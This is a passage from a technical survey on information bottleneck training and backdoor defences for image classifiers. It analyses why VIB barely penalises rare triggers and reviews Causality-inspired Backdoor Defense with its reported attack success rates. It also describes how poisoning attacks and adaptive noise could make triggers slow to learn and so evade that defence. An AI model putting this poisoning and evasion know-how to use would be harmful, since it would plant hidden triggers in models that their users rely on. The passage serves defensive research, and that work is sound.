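A short calculation suggests that VIB penalises a rare trigger very lightly. Suppose the encoder uses one entry of z to record whether a feature is present. Let p be the share of images with the feature, and let d be the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations. If the noise is the same in both cases and the encoder chooses the scale with the lowest penalty, the average penalty is

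½ log₂(1 + p(1 − p)d²) bits.

At d = 6, the classifier can tell the two cases apart almost perfectly. The average penalty is then 1.66 bits for a feature that appears in half the images and 0.22 bits for a trigger that appears in 1% of them.

In the earlier ten-class example with a dirty-label trigger, knowing whether the trigger was present gave about 0.07 bits of information per image about the label at a poisoning rate of 1%. Recording the trigger therefore lowers the VIB loss unless β is above 0.07/0.22, or roughly 0.3. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the threshold is about 0.4. Alemi and colleagues got their best MNIST results with β between 0.001 and 0.01, and the error rate rose steeply above that range. At those settings, β is at least 30 times too small for the penalty to outweigh the benefit of recording the trigger.

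This assumes that training finds the best way to encode the trigger. A real encoder may find a worse one, or lose the trigger because the gradient from a few poisoned images is weak, so the threshold could be lower in practice.

### Choosing β

Too little compression looks like ordinary overfitting. The standard deviations shrink towards zero, the network becomes almost deterministic, and test error is higher than training error. With too much compression, the representations of different classes overlap and eventually collapse into one. On MNIST, Alemi and colleagues saw this when the representation held less than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, the amount needed to distinguish ten equally common digits. Because the KL divergence is an upper bound on I(X;Z), an average below 3.3 bits on such a task means that β is too high.

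Between these extremes, people normally choose β by accuracy on a validation set. If the validation images come from the same source as the training images, they contain the same shortcut, and the β with the highest accuracy may preserve it. Accuracy on clean validation images shows whether compression has damaged the ordinary task, but not whether a backdoor trigger still works.

Alemi and colleagues suggest a way to choose β using only the training set. The classifier can predict from one random draw of z or average its predictions over several draws (they used twelve). Averaging reduced the error at intermediate values of β, and the best values of β were roughly where this advantage disappeared. They did not study the idea further.

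Zhai and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, choose the β at the knee of the curve of I(Z;Y) against I(X;Z). As β falls from a high value, both quantities rise together until the knee, after which I(Z;Y) levels off while I(X;Z) keeps rising. On MNIST, raising β up to its value at the knee barely changed clean accuracy and improved accuracy on images with small adversarial perturbations, which are pixel changes calculated to cause a mistake. Raising β further reduced both accuracies.

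However, the knee rule can select a shortcut. In the earlier Colored MNIST example, encoding the digit's shape as well as colour takes many more bits but adds little information about the label. The curve therefore rises steeply until the representation contains colour, then flattens. At the knee, the network keeps colour and discards the digit's shape.

Without shortcut-free data, a defender can find a β that avoids overfitting and collapse, but cannot tell whether the network still uses the shortcut. A defender who suspects a particular feature can train networks at several values of β and run the shuffling test on each.

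### Adding a second code for the rest of the image

The nuisance-extended bottleneck of Jeong and colleagues keeps every signal related to the label in Z and puts everything else in a second representation, Zₙ. To train it, they combine VIB with an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Each training step works as follows:

1. The encoder outputs means and standard deviations for both Z and Zₙ, and the program draws a sample of each.
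2. A decoder reconstructs the image from the two samples together. The reconstruction loss is the squared error divided by the squared size of the image, so bright images do not dominate.
3. An opposing network tries to predict the label from Zₙ. The encoder learns to make this network give every class the same probability, which removes information about the label from Zₙ.
4. A second opposing network tries to distinguish the pair (Z, Zₙ) from random draws of a standard normal distribution. The encoder learns to fool it. The entries of a standard normal vector are independent, so success makes Z and Zₙ independent too.
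5. The classifier predicts the label from Z, with the usual VIB loss.

The full loss is the sum of the VIB loss, α times the reconstruction loss, and the losses from the two opposing networks. Jeong and colleagues used α = 10 and β = 0.0001. Training alternates between updating the opposing networks and updating the encoder and decoder.

The design has to keep fine detail that a classifier normally discards in its later layers. In convolutional networks, Jeong and colleagues therefore compute both codes from the mean and variance of the features at several layers. In vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, Z is an average over the patches, and Zₙ represents each patch with one of 256 learned vectors.

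Their main test was CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise, to CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. The networks were small vision transformers trained without these corruptions. The error rates were:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C, average | CIFAR-10-C, highest severity | CIFAR-100-C, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.08% | 16.0% | 26.5% | 41.3% |
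| VIB | 5.98% | 15.2% | 24.9% | 42.2% |
| Nuisance-extended | 4.97% | 12.3% | 19.5% | 35.8% |
| PixMix | 5.43% | 10.3% | 14.9% | 32.0% |
| Nuisance-extended with PixMix | 4.67% | 8.08% | 11.4% | 28.8% |

Plain VIB did slightly better than ordinary training on CIFAR-10-C and slightly worse on CIFAR-100-C. The nuisance-extended version cut the error at the highest corruption severity from 26.5% to 19.5%. PixMix, which mixes patterns and fractals into the training images, did even better on corrupted images, and combining the two methods worked best.

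On ResNet-18, a convolutional network, the error at the highest severity fell similarly, from 43.5% to 37.0%. But the error on clean images rose from 5.71% to 7.07%.

On ResNet-18, stronger compression raised the average error on CIFAR-10-C from 23.3% at β = 0.0001 to 24.5% at 0.001 and 26.3% at 0.01, compared with 26.1% for ordinary training. Removing the reconstruction loss raised the error from 23.3% to 29.2%. From the same 23.3% baseline, removing the adversarial network that predicts the label from Zₙ raised the error only to 24.1%, and removing the independence loss lowered it to 22.4%. Most of the benefit seems to come from making the network encode the whole image rather than from restricting the information in Z.

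Corruptions such as fog also have no relation to the training labels, which is the easiest case for compression in theory. The background tests are closer to the problem of shortcuts. Jeong and colleagues used the test images of Xiao and colleagues, with two sizes of vision transformer trained on ImageNet. These are the accuracies:

| Test images | Small, ordinary | Small, nuisance-extended | Larger, ordinary | Larger, nuisance-extended |
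|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.3% | 95.5% | 96.0% | 96.1% |
| Background only | 20.3% | 17.8% | 24.2% | 21.1% |
| Background from the same class | 86.3% | 88.3% | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| Background from a random class | 77.8% | 80.5% | 80.1% | 81.8% |

The gap between the last two rows, which measures the effect of a misleading background, fell from 8.5 to 7.8 points for the small network and from 7.3 to 7.1 for the larger one. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose by more than the gap fell, but most of that improvement also appeared when the new background came from the right class, so the networks had mainly become better at handling cut-and-pasted pictures. The comparison did not include VIB, so it does not separate the effect of the second code from that of the penalty.

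On corrupted MNIST digits, the nuisance-extended version reduced the average error from 34.5% with ordinary training to 29.8%, while plain VIB raised it to 37.6%. But the nuisance-extended version increased error on two corruptions that add a pattern to the image, from 76.6% to 82.0% with stripes and from 27.3% to 33.9% with zigzags.

The second code also helps recognise unfamiliar images. Jeong and colleagues scored each image partly by how probable its Zₙ was under the standard normal distribution. They tested this score on a benchmark that counts corrupted CIFAR-10 images as familiar and images from other datasets as unfamiliar. Its average AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one, was 87.2%, compared with 78.4% for the previous best method. The score would be less useful for screening out a trigger if the encoder had already been trained on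 images containing it.

Jeong and colleagues did not test the method on backdoors. With a dirty-label trigger, its losses would probably help the attacker. The decoder needs information about the trigger to reconstruct the image, and the opposing network pushes that information out of Zₙ and into Z.

### Measuring dependence with kernels

The *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) is another substitute for mutual information. It compares pairs of examples. If images that resemble each other also have similar representations, HSIC is high, and if the two kinds of similarity are unrelated, it is near zero. For n examples, the usual estimate is

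HSIC = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²,

where K holds the similarities between all pairs of inputs, L holds those between their representations, H subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. The functions that compute the similarities are called kernels. An HSIC bottleneck penalises dependence between X and Z and rewards dependence between Z and Y. It needs neither noise nor a reference distribution, but the result depends on the choice of kernel.

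Replacing mutual information with HSIC does not remove the preference for shortcuts. With a kernel that gives two examples a similarity of 1 if they have the same value and 0 otherwise, the HSIC of two balanced yes-or-no variables with correlation ρ is ρ²/4. In Colored MNIST, colour that agrees with the label 90% of the time has a correlation of 0.8 with it and scores 0.16. Shape, which agrees 75% of the time, has a correlation of 0.5 and scores 0.06. Colour scores higher than shape by about the same factor as with mutual information. Because the correlation is squared, HSIC also cannot detect a reversal in its sign. Wang, Jian and colleagues tested an HSIC penalty in 2021 against small adversarial perturbations of MNIST and CIFAR images, which is a different problem from shortcuts.

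### Adding a bottleneck to invariance training

Ahuja and colleagues penalise the variance of the network's output or of an internal layer. Among all distributions with the same variance, the normal distribution has the highest entropy, so limiting the variance also limits the entropy. Their loss is the classification error, plus a penalty for violating invariance across environments, plus γ times the variance. The earlier comparison on Colored MNIST, Terra Incognita and COCO used this loss, so its results are not direct evidence about VIB.

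On Terra Incognita, the variance penalty improved on ordinary training by 6.6 points. This gain is fairly large compared with the standard deviations, which were 4.4 points for ordinary training and 2.1 for the bottleneck.

Adding the information bottleneck penalty to invariant risk minimisation (IRM) brought no clear benefit on artificial tasks where the invariant features don't fully determine the label. In one classification task with six training environments, the error was 0.33 with ordinary training, 0.14 with IRM and 0.19 with both penalties, with standard deviations of 0.18 or 0.19. All three errors were far above the 0.01 of a model trained with the spurious features shuffled. In a regression task with three environments, the mean squared error was 13.4 with ordinary training, 11.2 with IRM and 11.7 with both penalties.

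### Pruning a text classifier with VIB

In text, a few words can act as a shortcut. *Contrastive Variational Information Bottleneck for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is about classifiers that judge the opinion of one aspect of a restaurant or product, such as the food, when the review may also discuss others. It gives the example of a restaurant-review classifier that learns to associate "never had" with praise, whatever the reviewer is talking about.

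Their method multiplies each number in the hidden layers of BERT, a pretrained language network, by a noisy factor with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The penalty for each factor is proportional to

ln(1 + μ²/σ²).

A factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 gives ln 101 ≈ 4.6, while one with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 gives about 0.01. After training, the method removes the numbers whose μ²/σ² has fallen to zero. The factors are the same for every review, whereas a VIB encoder can set the noise separately for each input.

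Chang and colleagues trained this pruned network alongside an unpruned one. A *contrastive loss* pulls the two networks' representations of the same review together and pushes representations of different reviews apart. They tested the pruned network on reviews altered to reverse the opinion of the chosen aspect, reverse opinions of other aspects, or add aspects with the opposite opinion. On restaurant reviews, its accuracy fell from 87.6% on the originals to 77.5% on the altered reviews, while the strongest comparison network's fell from 86.6% to 71.6%. On laptop reviews, the pruned network's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 73.2% and the comparison network's from 78.2% to 66.3%.

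Those results come from using pruning and the contrastive loss together. Chang and colleagues also tested pruning without the contrastive loss on five sets of unaltered reviews, and it raised accuracy by 1.3 to 2.0 points. This is evidence that the penalty improves ordinary accuracy, but not that it removes shortcuts. The altered reviews test whether a network connects an opinion with the right aspect, not whether it ignores a rare word that an attacker inserted.

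### Causal bottlenecks

Some researchers have changed the term that rewards predicting the label, rather than the term that penalises keeping information about the input. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) points out that an ordinary bottleneck keeps features even if they predict the label only because something else influences both. In a drug trial where healthier patients choose to take the drug, for example, a bottleneck will keep information about patients' health, because health predicts recovery even if the drug has no effect.

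Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen replace I(Z;Y) with a causal version, which measures how much information Z gives about Y when an experimenter sets Z instead of observing it. An association due entirely to a common cause then counts as zero. In the bird example, putting a landbird in front of a lake does not make it a waterbird, so the objective would not reward encoding the background.

The same reasoning applies to triggers. The attacker's decision to poison an image causes both the yellow square and the false label. Adding the square to another image does not change its correct label, so the trigger also earns no causal reward. But, as with invariance training, a defender would need either triggered images with correct labels or knowledge of how the attacker produced the data to measure this.

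*Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding* (2025) first uses an ordinary bottleneck, but only to remove noise from each kind of input. It then relies on a learned mask to divide the combined representation correctly into a causal part and a shortcut part. The method randomly recombines causal and shortcut parts to weaken the correlation between them. The paper calls this step "backdoor adjustment", a causal inference term unrelated to backdoor attacks.

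### From small perturbations to planted triggers

Much of the evidence that bottlenecks make networks more robust comes from tests with adversarial perturbations. Alemi and colleagues took 30 ImageNet pictures that their VIB network classified correctly and searched for small changes that would make the network classify them as "soccer ball". The attack succeeded on 17 of them, whereas it always succeeded against ordinary networks. The changes also had to be much larger, averaging 43.3 in size compared with 6.5 for an ordinary network trained on the same features. However, the VIB network still misclassified the other 13 pictures after the attack.

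Zhai and Zhang found less benefit from VIB. They compared it with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, using two attacks, three datasets and three perturbation sizes for each. VIB had lower accuracy than dropout in 14 of the 18 comparisons. With the smallest perturbation on MNIST, accuracy was 40.5% with ordinary training, 45.4% with VIB and 63.8% with dropout. Their own method, which penalises an estimate of I(X;Z) from MINE instead of adding noise, reached 89.5%.

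Even the better results against adversarial perturbations carry over poorly to planted triggers. An attacker calculates an adversarial perturbation after training, so the network was not trained to represent it. The small change in the input causes a small change in the means, which the noise can hide. A trigger, however, is in the training data and helps predict the labels, so the encoder can learn to turn even a faint pattern into a large change in the means.

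As β rose on MNIST, successful attacks against VIB changed fewer pixels but changed them more. This suggests that VIB may be weak against BadNets patches, which also make large changes to a few pixels.

An information bottleneck penalty may help somewhat against clean-label attacks such as Narcissus, which optimise the trigger to exploit features that networks already use. If compression makes those features harder to activate with a small change to the input, the attacker may need a stronger pattern. But the attacker can optimise the trigger against a network trained with a variational information bottleneck.

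Noise alone does not hide a trigger. Liu and colleagues trained their networks with random noise after the activations, but without a bottleneck penalty. With the Blend attack at a poisoning rate of 10%, the presence of the trigger has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the network's output probabilities carried about 0.44 bits of information about it. Without a penalty on large activations, a network can make the trigger's signal strong enough to overcome the noise. VIB adds that penalty, but the calculation above suggests the penalty is small for a rare trigger.

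None of these experiments tested a bottleneck penalty alone against a planted trigger, and there may be no published test that does. Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense uses a bottleneck term against backdoors, but only as part of a larger method with a second, deliberately backdoored network. A simple test would be to train VIB networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 data at many values of β and measure clean accuracy and attack success rate for each. If the calculation is right, a dirty-label backdoor should survive at every β that leaves the classifier useful.

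## Training a clean classifier against a deliberately backdoored one

Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD) combines an information bottleneck with a second network. The defender first trains one network briefly on the poisoned data, so that it learns the trigger and little else, and then trains another to predict the labels without relying on what the first one learned. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, designed CBD for a defender who controls training but has no known-clean examples and does not know how many images the attacker altered. CBD is the most direct use of a bottleneck against triggers, though the bottleneck probably contributes little.

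### The causal argument

CBD starts from a causal graph with three variables: the image X, the label Y and the attack B, which is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The arrow X → Y represents the ordinary case, in which the object in the image determines the label. The attacker adds a trigger to the image (B → X) and changes its label (B → Y). B is therefore a *confounder*, a common cause of X and Y, and creates a second path between them, X ← B → Y. A network trained on this data learns the associations along both paths.

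Causal inference has a standard correction for a confounder, the "backdoor adjustment":

P(Y|do(X)) = P(Y|X, B=0) P(B=0) + P(Y|X, B=1) P(B=1),

where do(X) means that someone sets the image instead of merely observing it. Zhang and colleagues cannot use the formula because the defender does not know B. Knowing B would not be enough either, since the formula also needs triggered images with their correct labels.

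The graph therefore motivates CBD but does not prove that it works. The graph also fits clean-label attacks badly. In those attacks, the attacker keeps the labels unchanged and uses them to choose which images to stamp, so the arrow should run from Y to B.

### Two networks and one loss

Since the defender cannot separate the two routes in the data, CBD tries to separate them in the representations of two networks:

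1. The defender trains the *backdoored network*, f_B, on the poisoned data with the usual cross-entropy loss for about five epochs (passes through the training set).
2. The defender freezes this network. Its representation R, the 64 numbers just before the output layer, should now record mainly the trigger.
3. The defender trains the *clean network*, f_C, from scratch on the same data for 100 epochs. Its representation Z also has 64 numbers.
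4. The defender discards the backdoored network and uses the clean one.

Stopping after five epochs makes sense if networks fit poisoned examples faster than clean ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with four attacks. After five epochs, the loss on triggered images was close to zero, while the loss on clean images was still falling.

Ideally, the clean network would minimise

β I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y) + I(Z;R).

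The first two terms are the information bottleneck. The third is a penalty on the information that Z shares with the backdoored network's representation. None of these quantities is easy to calculate for an image network, so the loss used in practice is

w(x) CE(f_C(x), y) + L_adv + β‖z‖²,

averaged over the training images. CE is the cross-entropy, w(x) is a weight for each example, and ‖z‖² is the sum of the squares of the 64 numbers in z.

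L_adv replaces I(Z;R). A small third network, the discriminator, receives pairs of representations, z and r. Some pairs come from the same image, and others are shuffled. The discriminator learns to score the matching pairs higher, and L_adv is the gap between the two average scores. The clean network learns to reduce this gap. If Z and R are independent, matching and shuffled pairs have the same distribution, so the gap is zero. L_adv measures dependence, but not in bits, so the penalty for a given amount of shared information is unknown.

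### How the weights treat individual examples

The weight of an example is

w(x) = CE(f_B(x), y) / [CE(f_B(x), y) + CE(f_C(x), y)].

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, had used the same formula against accidental shortcuts. An example gets a low weight if the backdoored network already fits it much better than the clean network does. Three invented examples show the effect:

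| Training example | Loss of backdoored network | Loss of clean network | Weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, learned by the backdoored network | 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Clean | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Poisoned, missed by the backdoored network | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

In the first row, the backdoored network gives the attacker's label a probability of 99%, and the clean network gives it 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. Ordinary training would push the clean network strongly towards the attacker's label, but the weight of 0.004 almost eliminates that push. The weighted loss is the product of the two losses divided by their sum, so it is always smaller than either loss. If the backdoored network has a loss of 0.01 on a poisoned example, that example can never add more than 0.01 to the total, however badly the clean network fits it.

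In the last row, the backdoored network has not learned the trigger, so the poisoned example gets nearly the same weight as a clean one. Its weighted loss is larger than the clean example's, so the clean network learns from it.

The clean network may still learn the trigger from a few poisoned images that the backdoored network misses, even if the rest have low weights. At a poisoning rate of 10%, CIFAR-10 has 5,000 poisoned images. If the backdoored network misses a tenth of them, 500 keep nearly full weight, as many as there are at a poisoning rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues found that a 1% rate was enough for BadNets to reach a 100% attack success rate (ASR) when there was no defence.

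The backdoored network also learns some easy clean images in five epochs, and these get low weights too. This does little harm if harder images of the same class keep higher weights, since the clean network can learn the class from those and then recognise the easy ones.

### What is left of the bottleneck

The penalty β‖z‖² is a simplified form of the penalty in the variational information bottleneck (VIB), ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). Zhang and colleagues set every σ to zero "for ease of optimization", so z = μ with no noise. They keep the sum of the μ² and drop the other terms as a constant.

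That constant is infinite at σ = 0. For 64 entries, the terms that depend on σ add up to about 167 bits at σ = 0.1 and 592 bits at σ = 0.001. The full penalty is still an upper bound on the mutual information at σ = 0, but an infinite bound is uninformative. Without the constant, the remaining term is not a bound, and in their slides on the method, Zhang and colleagues more accurately call it "L2 regularization", the usual name for a penalty on squared size.

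A short vector carries less information than a long one only if there is noise. Without it, the encoder can divide every entry of z by ten, which reduces the squared length by a factor of 100, and the next layer can multiply its weights by ten to recover the same prediction. Amjad and Geiger (2018) showed in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that, for networks without noise, the bottleneck objective is either infinite for almost all weights or constant over regions of them, so it provides no useful gradient for training. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about I(X;Z) for common activation functions, so on CIFAR-10 I(X;Z) normally stays at the 15.6 bits calculated earlier, whatever the value of β.

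A penalty on squared length can still affect training, because CBD also uses a small penalty on weights, which discourages the next layer from scaling z back up. But the length penalty is very weak against a rare trigger. Suppose the encoder adds a signal of length 10 to z whenever the trigger is present, in a direction it uses for nothing else. At a poisoning rate of 1%, this raises the average squared length by 0.01 × 100 = 1. With β = 0.001, the largest value Zhang and colleagues tried, the penalty rises by 0.001 nats. In the earlier ten-class example, recording the trigger saved about 0.05 nats (0.07 bits) per image at that poisoning rate, which is 50 times as much.

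### Which part does the work

Zhang and colleagues did not publish an ablation of CBD, which would remove one part at a time to show whether the method depends on the weights, the penalty on shared information or the squared-length penalty. Their appendix covers other network designs, the adaptive attack and running times, but every CBD result in it uses all three parts.

The earlier ten-class example, with 10% of the images stamped and labelled as class 0, gives some idea of the answer. Suppose that the backdoored network has done its job perfectly, so R records whether the trigger is present and nothing else. The true class then shares no information with R, because the attacker chose the images at random. The poisoned label shares 0.28 bits with R, because every stamped image has label 0. With β = 0.1 and no example weights, CBD's ideal objective gives these scores, where higher is better:

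| What Z keeps | Bits supplied about the label | Bits kept about the input | Bits shared with R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned label | 3.27 | 3.27 | 0.28 | 2.66 |
| The true class only | 2.85 | 3.32 | 0 | 2.51 |

The poisoned label still scores higher, even with a perfect record of the trigger to compare against. The penalty on shared information would have to be about 1.5 times as strong to reverse the order.

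Weighting the examples at 0.004 for poisoned images and 0.6 for clean ones cuts the poisoned images' share of the total weight from 10% to about 0.08%. Dropping the trigger then loses only about 0.008 bits of information about the label, compared with 0.42 without the weights. The 0.28-bit penalty on shared information now exceeds that loss, so in this calculation the clean network does better without the trigger. Real training may differ, because L_adv is not in bits and the weights change as the clean network learns.

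The penalty on shared information does not help against clean-label attacks. In the earlier example with half the cats stamped, the safe encoder and the backdoored one produce the same Z for every training image. Z therefore shares 0.19 bits with a record of the stamp in both cases, and the penalty cannot favour the safe encoder. The weights can help because they make the clean network learn mostly from unstamped cats, but few of these remain if the attacker has stamped nearly every cat.

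An ablation of a related defence also suggests that separating two representations is not enough. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, 2026) attached a small side branch to a network to absorb the trigger. When they still pushed the two branches' representations apart but removed the loss that made their predictions differ, the BadNets attack succeeded 96.84% of the time. They attribute this to the final classifier, which can adapt to whatever representation it receives. CBD's weights act on the labels themselves, so they may prevent this adaptation, but only an ablation of CBD could confirm it.

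### Results reported in 2023

Zhang and colleagues tested CBD on CIFAR-10, on GTSRB (photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes) and on a 12-class subset of ImageNet. The poisoning rate was 10%. Besides attacks described earlier, they used Trojan, which adds a visible patch, and Dynamic, which gives each image its own trigger. Without a defence, the average ASR was above 99% on all three datasets. With CBD, the ASRs were:

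| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.06% | 0.16% | 0.66% |
| Trojan | 1.24% | 0.12% | 0.72% |
| Blend | 1.96% | 0.90% | 1.82% |
| SIG | 0.25% | 5.41% | 0.45% |
| Dynamic | 0.86% | 0.96% | not tested |
| WaNet | 4.24% | 3.13% | not tested |
| Average | 1.60% | 1.82% | 0.91% |

The lowest average attack success rate (ASR) among the five rival defences was 4.53% on CIFAR-10, 3.42% on GTSRB and 2.36% on the ImageNet subset. These figures come from CBD's designers. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2025) re-tested CBD on CIFAR-10 in *Mind Control through Causal Inference* and measured an average ASR of 30.49%.

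An attack success rate (ASR) of 1% on CIFAR-10 is about as low as can be expected. Zhang and colleagues exclude images of the target class, so if a classifier has no backdoor, its ASR comes only from ordinary errors. If it misclassifies 13% of images and spreads the errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it assigns about 1.4% of images from other classes to the target class. By this standard, CBD completely removed the BadNets, Trojan and Dynamic backdoors on CIFAR-10, but WaNet still had some effect.

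GTSRB has 42 wrong classes, and CBD's error rate there was about 5%, so ordinary mistakes would account for an ASR of only about 0.1%. The 5.41% for SIG is therefore a clear sign of a surviving backdoor, as is the result for WaNet, which the text of the paper gives as 3.41% instead of 3.13%. (The reported average fits the higher figure better.)

Zhang and colleagues suggest that WaNet's warping is harder for the backdoored network to capture than a patch, which leaves the clean network less able to separate the trigger from real features. This is plausible for WaNet. They offer a similar explanation for SIG, but it fits less well because SIG had the lowest attack success rate of the six attacks on CIFAR-10.

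CBD had little effect on clean accuracy. With unpoisoned CIFAR-10 training data, clean accuracy was 88.95% for CBD and 89.14% for ordinary training. With poisoned training data, CBD averaged 87.00% and ordinary training 85.14%, probably because the false labels also interfere with learning the real classes. On GTSRB, CBD lowered clean accuracy by about 1.2 points whether or not the training data was poisoned.

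The ASR rose with the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10:

| Poisoning rate | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.62% | 1.13% | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| 5% | 0.93% | 1.10% | 0.73% | 1.07% |
| 10% | 1.06% | 1.24% | 1.96% | 4.24% |
| 20% | 1.16% | 1.57% | 5.17% | 5.72% |
| 50% | 1.47% | 2.31% | 8.14% | 8.75% |

At a rate of 50%, clean accuracy under the Blend attack was 85.56% with CBD and 69.67% without it. Under BadNets at the same rate, it was 78.88% with CBD and 79.45% without it.

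CBD did best at the lowest rate, 1%, even though the backdoored network has the fewest triggered images to learn from at that rate. There are still 500 triggered images in CIFAR-10 at 1%, and the network trains on each about five times. Rates well below 1% would be a harder test of whether five epochs are enough, but the paper does not include any.

CBD also worked with a deeper convolutional network and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, where the ASR for four attacks stayed between 0.89% and 3.80%. Training took only 11% to 17% longer than usual, for example 1,317 seconds instead of 1,152 on CIFAR-10 with BadNets. Another defence, which first trains its encoder without labels, took 5,280 seconds.

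### When the trigger is slow to learn

CBD fails if the backdoored network has not learned the trigger by the time its training stops. Its representation R then contains no information about the trigger, so penalising the information that the clean network shares with R does not keep the trigger out. The example weights do not distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones, and the squared-length penalty is too weak to compensate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this condition and designed an adaptive attack to bring it about.

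In this attack, the attacker adds faint noise to each poisoned image, changing no pixel by more than 8/255 of its range. While a network trains for ten epochs, the attacker keeps adjusting the noise to raise the loss on the poisoned images. The noisy images then go into the victim's training set, where the attacker hopes that the trigger will be slow to learn. Without a defence, the modified attacks still succeeded more than 97% of the time. With CBD, the ASRs on CIFAR-10 were:

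| Attack | Original version | With added noise |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.06% | 4.31% |
| Trojan | 1.24% | 3.77% |
| Blend | 1.96% | 2.57% |
| WaNet | 4.24% | 5.19% |

The noise raised the attack success rate for every attack, but CBD still blocked at least 94% of attempts. Zhang and colleagues think the noise probably worked only on the network the attacker had calculated it for, and not on one with different random starting weights. If they are right, the victim's backdoored network still learned the trigger early, so the experiment did not test CBD against a trigger that is learned slowly. An attacker could try to make the noise work on other networks by optimising it against many at once.

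Later work suggests that there are simpler ways to make a trigger slow to learn. *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, a 2021 defence by Li and colleagues, also assumes that networks fit poisoned examples first. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) tested that assumption with different numbers of target classes. The loss on poisoned examples fell rapidly only when there was a single target class. With ten, it was higher than the loss on clean examples. One likely reason is that a network with a single target only has to detect the trigger, whereas with several targets it must also choose the label.

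CBD can give poisoned examples more weight than clean ones if the backdoored network has a higher loss on the poisoned examples. Suppose the backdoored network has a loss of 2.5 on a poisoned example and 1.5 on a clean one, and the clean network has a loss of 1.0 on both. The poisoned example then gets a weight of 0.71 and the clean one 0.60.

Even with one target class, the assumption does not always hold. *BackdoorBench* (2024) reports some BadNets cases in which the loss on poisoned examples was no lower than on clean ones. According to *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), the assumption typically holds for large triggers and high poisoning rates but fails for weak attacks. It also fails when the attacker adds *cover samples*, images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. These prevent the network from learning to predict the target class from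 the trigger alone.

Defenders with little computing power often download an encoder and train only the last few layers on their own data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Secure Transfer Learning* that, in this setting, how much sooner the model learns backdoor data than clean data depends on the attack and on whether the attacker poisoned the encoder, the data or both.

Training the backdoored network for longer would catch some slower triggers, but the network would also learn more of the real classes. If its loss on the clean example in the first table fell from 1.5 to 0.1, the example's weight would fall from 0.6 to 0.09. R would also contain more information about the true class, and the penalty on shared information would push that information out of Z. The best number of epochs therefore depends on the trigger, which the defender does not know. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026)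 note in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* that attacks vary in how hard they are to learn.

Zhang and colleagues chose between three, five and eight epochs by cross-validation. They repeatedly held out a fifth of the poisoned training set and picked the settings with the highest average accuracy on the held-out images. But some of those images are poisoned too, and giving them the attacker's label counts as correct. If BadNets poisons 10% of CIFAR-10, stamping images from all classes, a backdoored classifier with 85% clean accuracy would score about 87% on the held-out images. CBD's classifier, with 87% clean accuracy, would score only about 80%. This may have made little difference to the published results, because there were only three options and all were small numbers of epochs. A defender who searched a wider range in the same way could select settings that leave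 the final classifier backdoored.

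## Decoy branches and models that learn only the bias

A defender who can't stop a network from learning an easy feature, such as the background or a trigger, can have a small model or side branch learn it instead. The main network learns what is left, and the defender discards the small part before using the classifier. CBD does this with a deliberately backdoored network. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the general idea "be different" supervision, because training pushes the final model away from one that is biased on purpose. Researchers first used this approach against accidental shortcuts.

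### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues train a biased network and a main network side by side. The biased network minimises

(1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability it gives to the recorded label and q is a number between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. At q = 0.5, the multiplier for an image with p = 0.9 is three times the multiplier for one with p = 0.1. The biased network therefore keeps practising on images it already finds easy and mostly ignores the ones that contradict the shortcut. The main network gives more weight to the images that the biased network gets wrong, using the formula that CBD later borrowed.

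In one experiment on a version of Colored MNIST, each digit had its own colour in 99.5% of the training images. On test images that combined digits and colours evenly, accuracy rose from 35.3% with ordinary training to 63.4%. Group DRO, which needs a colour label for every training image, scored 59.7%.

The method relies on the shortcut being easier to learn than the real feature. Nam and colleagues tested the reverse case by training networks to predict the colour, with the digit as the misleading feature. Ordinary training then reached 99.97% accuracy, so the misleading digit did no harm.

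### Product of experts

Another way to use a biased model is to multiply its predictions by the main model's. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a model that sees only the known shortcut, then train the main model on the loss of the combined prediction

softmax(log p + log b),

where p and b are the probabilities that the main model and the bias-only model give to each class. This combination is a *product of experts*. At test time, the main model works alone.

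Suppose that the main model is still undecided about three pictures of waterbirds and gives the right label a probability of 0.5 each time:

| Training image | Background-only model's probability for "waterbird" | Combined probability | Push on the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| On water | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
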